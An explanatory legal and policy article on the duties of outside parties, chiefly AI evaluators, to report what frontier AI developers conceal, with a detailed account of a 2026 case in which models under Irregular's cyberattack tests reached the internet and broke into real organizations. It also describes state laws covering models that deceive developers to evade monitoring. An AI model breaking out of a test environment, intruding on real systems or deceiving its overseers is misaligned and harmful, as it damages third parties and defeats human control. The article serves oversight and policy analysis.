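# Duties of outside parties to report what AI developers conceal about safety

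## Who outside a developer can know, and where the law starts

A duty to report is a legal or professional obligation to tell an authority about something, with a penalty for staying silent. Most reporting duties fall on the company whose product or conduct creates the danger, but a few fall on outsiders. In several countries, auditors must report certain frauds by their clients, and banks must report customers whose money they suspect is criminal. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of what they find. When a developer keeps a bad result from regulators and the public, an evaluator, a customer or a rival may still learn of it. Whether that outsider has to report it, and how sure it must be before the duty applies, depends largely on rules that legislators and professional bodies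 wrote with other industries in mind.

Proposals for AI reporting have tended to start with the developer because it holds most of the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers send safety information to governments and to one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive much of the same material and advise on it. This works as long as developers are candid, since outsiders rely on the facts developers supply.

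### Who can find out

An outside party is a person or organization that is neither the developer nor one of its employees. Outside parties differ in how easily they can learn two separate facts: that a model is dangerous in some respect, and that its developer knew this and concealed it.

Evaluators, the outside bodies that test a developer's models or safeguards, are best placed to compare what happens inside the developer with what it publishes. Their work requires access, sometimes to unreleased models and sometimes to internal logs and the staff who ran earlier tests. One evaluator may work for several rivals at once; the testing firm Irregular informed four developers about its tests in 2026. Auditors check a company's compliance or its statements against a standard and sign a report, so they may read internal records that an evaluator never asks for.

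Customers learn from failures in use. A hospital that builds a model into its triage software may see the same dangerous answer fifty times and still have no way of telling whether the developer saw it before release. A supplier, such as a cloud company that rents out computers, can tell from its logs when a training run began and how much computing power it used, but usually not what the model produced. Competitors learn indirectly, through tests that several companies share or from an engineer who used to work for the developer. Victims know about the harm, often before anyone else does, but seldom know much about its cause.

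Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, review incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and give some idea of how much people outside a company add to its own reports. In an emergency-room study they cite, hospital staff identified most of the new incidents, but reports from patients, families and risk managers also helped. Another study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had also submitted. Pesticide harms appear far from the factory, and a much wider range of sources reports them: farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments.

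Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly spread along the supply chain. That seems right for harm that occurs when a system is used. It is less helpful for concealed test results, because any mechanic can see the dent from a bird strike, while a developer that drops a failed test leaves nothing in public view. Few outsiders could report such results, and nearly all of them learned of the results in confidence.

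### Duty, permission and protection

An outsider who finds something out may have a duty to report it, permission to report it, or protection for reporting it, and one can exist without the others. Permission means being free, but not obliged, to tell an authority. Protection means that someone who reports in good faith does not suffer for it. A safe harbour, for example, is a rule that shields the reporter from liability, including liability for breach of confidence.

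An evaluator whose contract allows it to write to a regulator has permission to report, but it has no protection if the developer may respond by cancelling the contract. An evaluator with a duty to report and no safe harbour is worse off, since it can be penalised for staying silent and sued for reporting. Rules against dismissal, the usual protection for employees, do little for outsiders such as customers, because a developer can retaliate by cutting off their access to the model.

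Wei and Heim point to another choice, between systems for learning from accidents and systems for holding someone responsible. They found that few systems do both, because people will not volunteer their own mistakes to a body that may fine them. An outsider reporting on a developer has less to fear from a fine, which would fall on somebody else, but it could lose its business relationship with the developer.

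American criminal law treats silence far more leniently than active concealment or false statements, which often accompany it. An evaluator that learns of a dropped test and does nothing is silent. If it deletes its own copy of the logs to keep them from investigators, it is actively concealing the result. If it tells an investigator that the model passed every test, it is making a false statement.

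In common-law countries, a person who did not cause a danger usually has no duty to warn the authorities about it. One reason is that a general duty to speak would bind everyone who happened to overhear something, whereas a prohibition on doing harm leaves people free to get on with their lives. It would also be hard to say which of a hundred silent people deserved the penalty. Reports based on thin evidence hurt innocent people, and much useful work, including safety testing, depends on clients trusting outsiders with secrets. Exceptions therefore apply to particular roles and relationships, and a legislature or a profession generally has to create them.

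### Misprision of felony

Under section 4 of title 18 of the United States Code, a person commits misprision of felony if they know that someone has committed a federal felony, conceal it, and do not tell a judge or another authority as soon as possible. This can look like a general duty to report, but it applies only to people who also conceal the felony. Shannonhouse, in *Misprision of a Federal Felony*, dates the offence back more than 700 years and its present name to 1557, and concludes that it should not continue in its present form. According to *9th Circuit Clarifies Elements of Misprision of Felony*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, Congress first enacted a functionally identical version in the Crimes Act of 1790.

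A prosecutor has to prove five things, as the Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)* sets them out. This is the model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western states, in its revision of March 2026:

1. Someone committed a federal felony.
2. The defendant knew of it.
3. The defendant knew that the conduct was a federal felony, which in practice means knowing that it carried more than a year in prison.
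4. The defendant failed to notify a federal authority as soon as possible.
5. The defendant did some affirmative act to conceal the crime.

The fifth element greatly limits the fourth. Jurors are told explicitly that merely failing to report a federal felony is not a crime. The rule goes back at least to *Lancey v. United States* (1966), where the Ninth Circuit held that silence without an affirmative act was insufficient evidence.

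In later cases, courts treated lying differently from withholding information. LexPlug's *United States v. Ronald James Ciambrone*, a brief of a Ninth Circuit case about counterfeiters, describes a man who told the authorities only some of what he knew. The court found no concealment because what he said was true and left the counterfeiters more exposed than if he had said nothing. The same court had ruled differently in an earlier case, *Hodges*, in which the defendant lied to the FBI. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, likewise upheld the conviction of a woman whose untruthful statement hid her husband's part in a bank robbery.

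The requirement is widespread, though its history is not quite uniform. Norton Tooby, a law practice, cites a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Roberts v. United States* (1980) as demanding some affirmative act. In a later case, the First Circuit nevertheless described the requirement as an interpretation that many other circuits had adopted, and said the defendant was making a serious argument for adopting it there. The defendant, a police officer, had given the Drug Enforcement Administration an accurate anonymous tip and then refused to say more.

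The most instructive recent case is that of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. In 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people from Uber's servers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan helped arrange a $100,000 payment to the hackers and an agreement that they would keep quiet. A jury convicted him of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed both convictions in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

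Sullivan was an insider, but the reasoning in the obstruction ruling can also apply to outsiders. He argued that withholding information could be a crime only if he personally had a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit left that question open, because neither side disputed that Uber had such a duty, and the jury must have found that Sullivan wilfully caused Uber to break it. Under the court's earlier decisions, a person who causes someone else to withhold information can be guilty even if he had no duty to disclose it himself. An evaluator with no obligation to report could therefore commit a crime by deliberately helping a developer hide facts that the developer had a duty to disclose to a federal investigation.

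Misprision rarely applies to ordinary silence about AI safety. It requires a federal felony, and leaving a failed test out of a published report is not automatically one. Lying to a federal agency or deceiving investors about the result might be. Even then, an outsider who knew everything and only kept quiet would not be committing misprision.

### What a confidentiality agreement can and cannot do

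Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access, and suppliers and business customers often sign one too. If they break it, the developer can sue for damages, seek an injunction and end the relationship. Even a lawsuit the developer would lose can deter a small testing firm, which may be unable to afford the defence. Employees who move to a competitor owe a similar duty to their former employer, so a competitor that learns something from them has its own reasons to say nothing.

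Courts can refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a contract term that would harm the public, and the standard example is a promise to hide a crime from investigators. *Sullivan* shows a related limit. The agreement with the hackers recast their theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws, and omitted that they had downloaded data. Sullivan argued that the agreement authorised their access retroactively. The Ninth Circuit held that authorisation depends on the moment of access, so no later agreement could change the fact that the access was a felony.

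The judges also thought Sullivan's reading could endanger honest researchers. If a company could revoke permission retroactively, it could make a researcher a criminal for access it had allowed at the time. The judges did not decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

*Sullivan* concerned a man who used a confidentiality agreement to cover up a crime. Nobody in the case had broken a promise of silence to warn the public, so it should not be read as a licence to break such agreements. An outsider who takes evidence of a crime to the authorities has a strong argument that the promise does not bind. The argument is much weaker when the secret is a dangerous but lawful fact, such as a failed test that no statute required the developer to publish. A contract clause that permits disclosure to a regulator removes most of the doubt. So does a statutory duty to report,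 because private parties cannot contract out of a statute that binds them.

### How sure the outsider must be

Anyone drafting a duty to report has to choose its trigger, which is the state of mind or evidence that starts the duty. Four triggers are common.

- Actual knowledge is awareness that the fact is so. Tribunals infer it from circumstances. In *Sullivan* the court pointed to an email in which he himself called the hackers "unauthorized", and to his past as a prosecutor of computer crime.
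- Reasonable belief is a belief that a reasonable person would hold on the evidence available. Some rules speak of credible evidence instead, which moves attention from the person's mind to the quality of the material.
- Suspicion is thinking that there is a real, more than fanciful possibility that the fact is so, roughly the sense that the English Court of Appeal gave the word in *Da Silva*, a money-laundering case.
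- Reason to know or suspect is an objective test. A person meets it when a reasonable person with the same information would have known or suspected, even if this person did not.

Knowledge, belief and suspicion form a descending scale of certainty. The objective test is not part of that scale, because it can apply to someone who never suspected anything.

A hypothetical case shows how the triggers differ. A developer publishes a report saying its new model passed every test for helping with cyberattacks, and hires an evaluator to check the work. The evaluator notices that the logs skip from run 46 to run 48. A crash or a clerical error would explain the gap. The evaluator neither knows nor reasonably believes that a failure was hidden. It has a suspicion only if someone on its team actually thinks a hidden result is a real possibility. Whether it has reason to suspect is an objective test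 that depends on what else it knows. If the developer's logs regularly skip numbers, a reasonable evaluator would not suspect concealment. If software assigns the numbers automatically and this is the only gap in two thousand runs, the test is arguably already met.

A few days later, one of the developer's engineers tells the evaluator over lunch that the model failed run 47 and that the team dropped it from the report. The evaluator can now hardly deny that it suspects concealment or has reason to suspect it. It probably also has a reasonable belief, provided that the engineer worked on the tests and was not joking. Actual knowledge is doubtful, because the engineer may be repeating gossip or may not know that colleagues threw the run out over a broken test. A tribunal could still infer knowledge from what the evaluator did next, for instance if its staff wrote to one another about the failure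 as settled fact.

Then the evaluator opens a shared folder and discovers that run 47 was a clear failure on a valid test, and that the published report leaves the result out. It now has actual knowledge of both the failure and the omission, so it also meets every lower trigger. It still does not know why the developer left the result out, or whether the developer has told a regulator privately. A rule that applies when an outsider knows of a failed test would bind the evaluator, while one that applies when an outsider knows of unlawful concealment might not. Which fact an outsider must know can therefore matter as much as which trigger the law uses.

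A duty to report that depends on knowledge also tempts people to avoid finding out. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this. American criminal law generally treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An evaluator that heard the engineer's story, believed it and then turned down an offer of the file would be at serious risk under that doctrine. An evaluator that only failed to follow up the gap in the numbering would not, because carelessness isn't enough for wilful blindness.

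A duty to inquire covers some of the remaining cases. It obliges a person to look into warning signs, and a person who stays ignorant breaches it if a competent check would have revealed the problem. In securities law, for example, an underwriter (the bank that brings a company's shares to market) needs to investigate the company to avoid liability for misleading statements, and must search harder once it is aware of "red flags" (Tuch, 2017, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*). A similar duty would require the evaluator to ask about run 47 on the first day, long before there was anything to report.

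### Why the law picks gatekeepers

The law imposes no duty by default, so a legislature needs a reason to place one on a particular outsider. In the classic account, *Gatekeepers*, the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. He used the term gatekeepers for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign the accounts.

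Kraakman starts with the limits of punishing wrongdoers directly. The state cannot watch everyone, and raising fines stops helping once an offender cannot pay them. A gatekeeper is already on the scene, sees the misconduct early and controls something the wrongdoer needs, so making it liable can prevent harm more cheaply than hiring more inspectors. Kraakman thought this would work only where, in substance, four conditions hold. The misconduct must be serious, and direct penalties must fail to deter it. The gatekeeper's own motives, such as protecting its reputation, must not be enough to make it act. The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging one. Finally, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

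AI evaluators already test models, so looking for concealed problems would add little to their work. But they are not a reliable check, because unless a law or a customer insists on an outside evaluation, a developer can release a model without one or hire a less curious evaluator. A cloud supplier has more power over a developer, which cannot train a large model without computers, but it sees much less of the evidence that would justify using that power. Another difficulty is that the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, an article on the outside experts whom companies hire to check their conduct, recommends that enforcers stop giving companies credit for relying on such experts unless the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least some transparency.

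Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who refuse to cooperate, from whistleblowers, who report. This distinction helps the case for requiring evaluators to report. If an evaluator walks away and the developer releases the model anyway, the refusal has protected nobody, whereas a report gives the facts to a regulator that may have the power to intervene. However, a reporting duty depends on a competent regulator, and developers may respond by showing their evaluators less.

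Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a duty of this kind for lawyers, banks and accountants in 2016, modeled on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to tell a regulator when they suspected wrongdoing by a client, and those that reported and went on acting in good faith would gain immunity from later claims. Tuch sees the appeal of requiring only suspicion, which gives gatekeepers less to gain from staying ignorant, but he has doubts about the immunity. If it were read narrowly, an underwriter that reported its suspicion would still have to investigate, and might be worse off because the report would prove that it had seen red flags. If it were read broadly, the underwriter could report early and stop looking.

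Tuch still supports the proposal, and suggests that gatekeepers working on the same transaction should share information, because they might not suspect anything until they compare what they know. For example, an evaluator might have a gap in the test logs, and a cloud supplier might have a record of computing time that appears in no published report. Under the usual confidentiality agreements, neither would be free to ask the other.

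## The testing firm Irregular and the four developers it informed in 2026

By the end of July 2026, the testing firm Irregular knew that AI models from four rival developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had broken into the computer systems of real organizations during security tests it had run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta confirmed their incidents between 30 July and 5 August. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after a press report. In the meantime, Irregular had not told the public that a fourth client was involved.

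Irregular's own mistake had helped cause the incidents, so anything it said about its clients would also be a statement about itself. The firm, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv. According to EDRM (2026), an organization for legal-technology professionals, Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million.

### How a sealed test reached real companies

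Before releasing a model, developers hire Irregular to test how well it can carry out a cyberattack. In a typical test, the model receives a fictional target and has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network. The developer switches off some of the public version's safeguards so that the test measures what the underlying model can do. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

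The prompts in these tests told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection on by mistake. In one exercise, the name Irregular had invented for the target company matched a real domain. Some models came across the real website and attacked it, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from mid-August, attributes the matching name to human error. Its engineers normally check an invented name against existing companies and websites, but they missed this domain because it was little known. The firm runs thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. It estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, mostly after hundreds of steps. The logs of such tests are full of simulated attacks, so a real one does not stand out.

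Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular should have solved this problem before it offered testing services. But the developers had the transcripts too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access and concedes that either company might have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly.

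### From April to September

Anthropic dates the earliest of the three incidents in its July account to April. In the most serious one, four runs of the same exercise hit the same company, took login credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, code from Anthropic's model ran on 15 real systems. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the incidents in May, which fits Google's account but not Anthropic's.

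The discovery began with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from another test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started reviewing its own test transcripts on Thursday 23 July. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations, and by Friday it had identified the three incidents. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization.

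On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations. It reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had discovered the breaches "this week", but by Anthropic's own dates it discovered them the week before.

Anthropic informed Irregular, which then informed the other three developers. Later reports that Irregular told all four laboratories omit this detail. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it on 29 July and also mentioned related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment. Google heard at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). That article also links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI describes as separate. It is not public exactly when Meta found out,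 though Irregular says it told every affected laboratory in late July.

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta's case came out through the press. Mann's report for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model had made changes to the other company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson then confirmed the breach on Wednesday 5 August, although The Next Web (2026) gives the date as 6 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the spokesperson's statement to CNN, which blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

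Google's case emerged another six weeks later, again through a newspaper report. The company confirmed the three intrusions on Friday 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. Google told the Guardian, whose article The Irish Times carried, that it had seen no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies knew. A spokesperson also said that Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, which does not specify which authorities or when.

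By then Anthropic had raised its own count of incidents from three to four. For its July review, it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In September Anthropic reported that it had come across this set in August, while preparing material for the independent evaluation organization METR, and had found the fourth incident there, dating from January.

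### What Irregular said in August

In the first week of August, a reporter asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the firm could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson added that there were no open issues, but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer.

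Irregular published its longer post on a Friday in the middle of the month. It had told Google about its incidents some two weeks earlier, but Google said nothing in public until five weeks after the post. Irregular nevertheless opened the post by saying that it had timed publication to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. Most readers would have concluded that every affected customer had spoken, and that there were three of them.

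Later in the post, Irregular described the timing differently, as a way to let "some of the relevant parties" complete their disclosures. That wording would be accurate even if one customer had not commented. The firm may have counted as relevant only the customers that intended to go public, or only those whose models had taken part in the exercise that the post examined in detail. The second reading is less plausible, because one of Google's three intrusions also began with an invented company name that belonged to a real company. In September Irregular confirmed that Google's case was part of the same problem, but it has not explained its August wording in its published comments.

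The post also left it unclear how many incidents there had been. Irregular wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had described three incidents, each with a different fictional scenario and a different victim. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also objected to Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. He said this was probably true but covered only the AI developers, not the companies their models had attacked.

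Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely but gave no date. On 19 September, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that the firm was still working on better methods. The white paper does not seem to have appeared by early October.

### What obliged Irregular to speak

Irregular's contracts with the developers are not public. They almost certainly contain the usual confidentiality terms, and naming Google could have breached them, but the contracts may have included little about accidents. After the incident, OpenAI said it would establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing. Irregular called for better ways to share information between organizations and for rules agreed in advance on handing over evidence such as transcripts.

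The companies that the models had attacked had the best claim to a warning. Common-law courts are more likely to find a duty to warn when someone's own conduct created the danger, even by accident, so Irregular could not rely on a bystander's usual freedom to stay silent. But this duty is owed to the people in danger, not to regulators or the public. Data-breach laws generally require the organization that held the data to report its loss. Here that was the victim, but the two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and had no reason to report anything until it contacted them.

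Irregular seems to have done what was necessary to notify the victims. It had written that it ensured they were notified, although The Record wrote that the August post did not say whether they had been. Google and OpenAI also say the affected companies know. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach its third victim.

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, but it does not require anyone to report a break-in. A prosecution would be difficult because nobody at Irregular or the developers appears to have intended the models to leave the simulation. Misprision fits just as poorly, because without that intent there was probably no felony to report. The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether the police had contacted them, and none answered.

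American state laws on frontier AI require developers to report incidents, so they did not apply to Irregular as a contractor testing other companies' models. As far as the public record shows, Irregular had obligations to its clients and probably to the victims, but no legal duty to tell a regulator or the public about Google.

If the law had required evaluators to report such incidents, the choice of trigger would have mattered far more in the spring than in August. By the time Irregular told Google what had happened, it had actual knowledge, which would have met even the strictest trigger. Between April and late July it apparently knew nothing, although the evidence was in its logs. A duty based on actual knowledge or on suspicion would not have applied in those months. An objective test might have, if a competent evaluator would have read the logs and noticed traffic leaving the simulation.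 Irregular could answer that its monitoring tools flag almost everything in a simulated cyberattack, so a reasonable person would have learned very little from one more alarm.

### Whether it should have spoken anyway

Irregular had reasons to leave the announcement to its clients. Each developer had to work out what its model had done and contact the victims, and a contractor that spoke first might have got the facts wrong or exposed a company still repairing its systems. The investigation was unfinished, and even Anthropic, with full access to its own transcripts, published a count in July that it had to correct in September. A public warning would not have prevented further break-ins either. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had already cut off internet access for every model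 it tested.

Irregular also risked losing clients if it named them without permission. These arguments justify withholding Google's name and details that could identify a victim, but they are a much weaker justification for the sentence about "all relevant customers". Irregular could have written that it had informed every affected customer and that some had not commented publicly. That would have been accurate at the time and would have respected the clients' processes just as well. It would not have protected Google completely, because few companies build models of this kind and Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. But the firm could also have left out the sentence about timing.

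The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, faced a similar problem in the same weeks and was much more open than Irregular. On 28 July it detected that models in one of its own evaluations had gone beyond their permitted targets. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published a report almost immediately. AISI named the models, counted 19 events, said when it had detected them and promised an independent review. The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular. AISI does not depend on developers for its income, and it found that its incidents had done no harm, so it had less to lose by being frank.

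Google's reason for staying silent deserves some weight. By its account, nobody suffered damage and the model stopped by itself, whereas Anthropic's oldest model continued after recognising that its target was real. Still, Gemini had entered three companies' protected systems without permission, and the public had only Google's word that this was harmless. Google's silence also affected how people understood the other cases. Constantin argues that four laboratories independently losing control of their models would reveal something about what AI can do, while a single faulty test environment points to a problem with managing a supplier. In August, only Irregular and those it had told could see how many laboratories the fault had affected.

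Most of this information could have gone to an authority in confidence. If Irregular had sent a regulator the same short notice for each affected client, the regulator could have compared the cases and checked that every victim knew, without any client having to appear in the newspapers. Google says it notified authorities, so something similar may have happened in its case, but Irregular has not said whether it contacted any regulator itself.

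Members of Congress questioned the developers that had already disclosed incidents. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, asking when it had been in contact with Irregular, when it had notified the victim and whether it had told any federal agency. She called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of frontier models. Three days later Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, and which internal rules governed when such events had to be reported to victims, the police or other developers. They also wrote to OpenAI. Google had disclosed nothing, so the lawmakers had no public reason to write to it.

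Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. He wanted a reply by 15 September. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists other official inquiries, by a Republican senator and by state attorneys general, all of which concern OpenAI. No official inquiry addressed to Irregular itself appears to be public.

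## American laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. Only California's was in force in 2026 when models that Irregular was testing broke into real companies. None of these laws requires evaluators, auditors, customers or any other outsiders to report anything about a developer, although members of the public may use the same reporting channels.

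Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, New York's governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modelled on the other two, with compulsory independent audits added. Most of the Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

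All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier obligations, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

### What counts as an incident

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text of SB 53, which the online archive of AI laws AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds, and New York and Illinois copied them closely:

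- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

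A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade human control.

These thresholds are high enough that the developers themselves probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the 2026 break-ins, unless one of the models was also deceiving its developer. The break-ins were cyberattacks without much human supervision, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

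The deception category excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception, which is where evaluators would be most likely to see it. A model that unexpectedly disabled the developer's monitoring during a test of its coding ability could still qualify. The definition also refers to deception of the developer, so it might not cover a model that fooled only the evaluator.

A concealed test result is usually not an incident, because a failed test harms nobody by itself. In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer dropped the failed run 47 and announced that its model had passed every test. Concealing that run would not trigger the duty to report incidents, but the announcement could break a different rule in all three laws, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must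 also summarize the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model.

### Who must report, and when the clock starts

In every case, the party required to report is the frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the New York deadline. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives the penalties and the name of the receiving office. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the Illinois terms.

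| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
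| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so, so its duty lacks the sanction that normally makes a duty to report effective.

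California's act does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it has discovered an incident only once it has confirmed what happened, which would bring the trigger close to actual knowledge. That argument is much harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough facts for a reasonable belief, whether or not its managers have drawn the conclusion. Neither state's trigger requires the developer to look for those facts.

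Suppose an evaluator emails a developer at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 with logs that show the developer's model deceiving the company's staff and switching off their monitoring, in a way that clearly meets the definition. In New York and Illinois, the developer must report by noon on Thursday. In California, it must report by 16 March if reading the email counts as discovery. If discovery means confirming the evaluator's account, and that takes ten days, the deadline is 26 March.

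An outsider can therefore start the developer's reporting period by telling it what happened. If an evaluator keeps the logs to itself, the period doesn't start, because the developer hasn't learned of the incident. A state might reply that the evaluator was the developer's agent, and that the law often treats an agent's knowledge as its principal's, but that argument is awkward to make about a firm hired for its independence.

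### The channels open to the public

Each law requires the state to set up a mechanism through which developers and members of the public can report safety incidents. The Governor of California (2025) listed this mechanism among SB 53's main safety measures when he signed the law. Anyone filing a report gives the date of the incident, briefly explains why it qualifies, describes what happened and indicates whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The definitions do not exclude customers, competitors or evaluators' employees from being members of the public.

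Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, so they could lawfully leave an evaluator's detailed report unread. The laws also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which protects the developer's secrets and gives an outside reporter some privacy. They do not give that reporter a safe harbour. An evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement by making a report must rely on the general arguments about public policy.

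The reporting channels are for critical safety incidents, but an outsider is more likely to learn that a published safety report is false. In all three states, the attorney general enforces the ban on false statements, and anyone can write to that office about a violation. But the laws set up no procedure for such complaints from outsiders.

### An Illinois audit from 2028

Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent outsider who could find concealment. A large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, the published reports and the ban on false statements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the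 fee depend on the findings.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may set security conditions, including making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, restricting note-taking, forbidding copying and requiring confidentiality.

The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them and recommendations. The report also includes an assessment of the developer's internal controls, a list of the information reviewed and a disclosure of conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. If a large developer had left run 47 out of its published results, the omission could well count as a material deviation.

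The report goes to the developer, which keeps an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The developer decides what to redact, but it may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It generally has to describe and justify each redaction. It may not redact a test result because the result is embarrassing, but it could claim a cybersecurity reason in good faith if the test was about cyberattacks.

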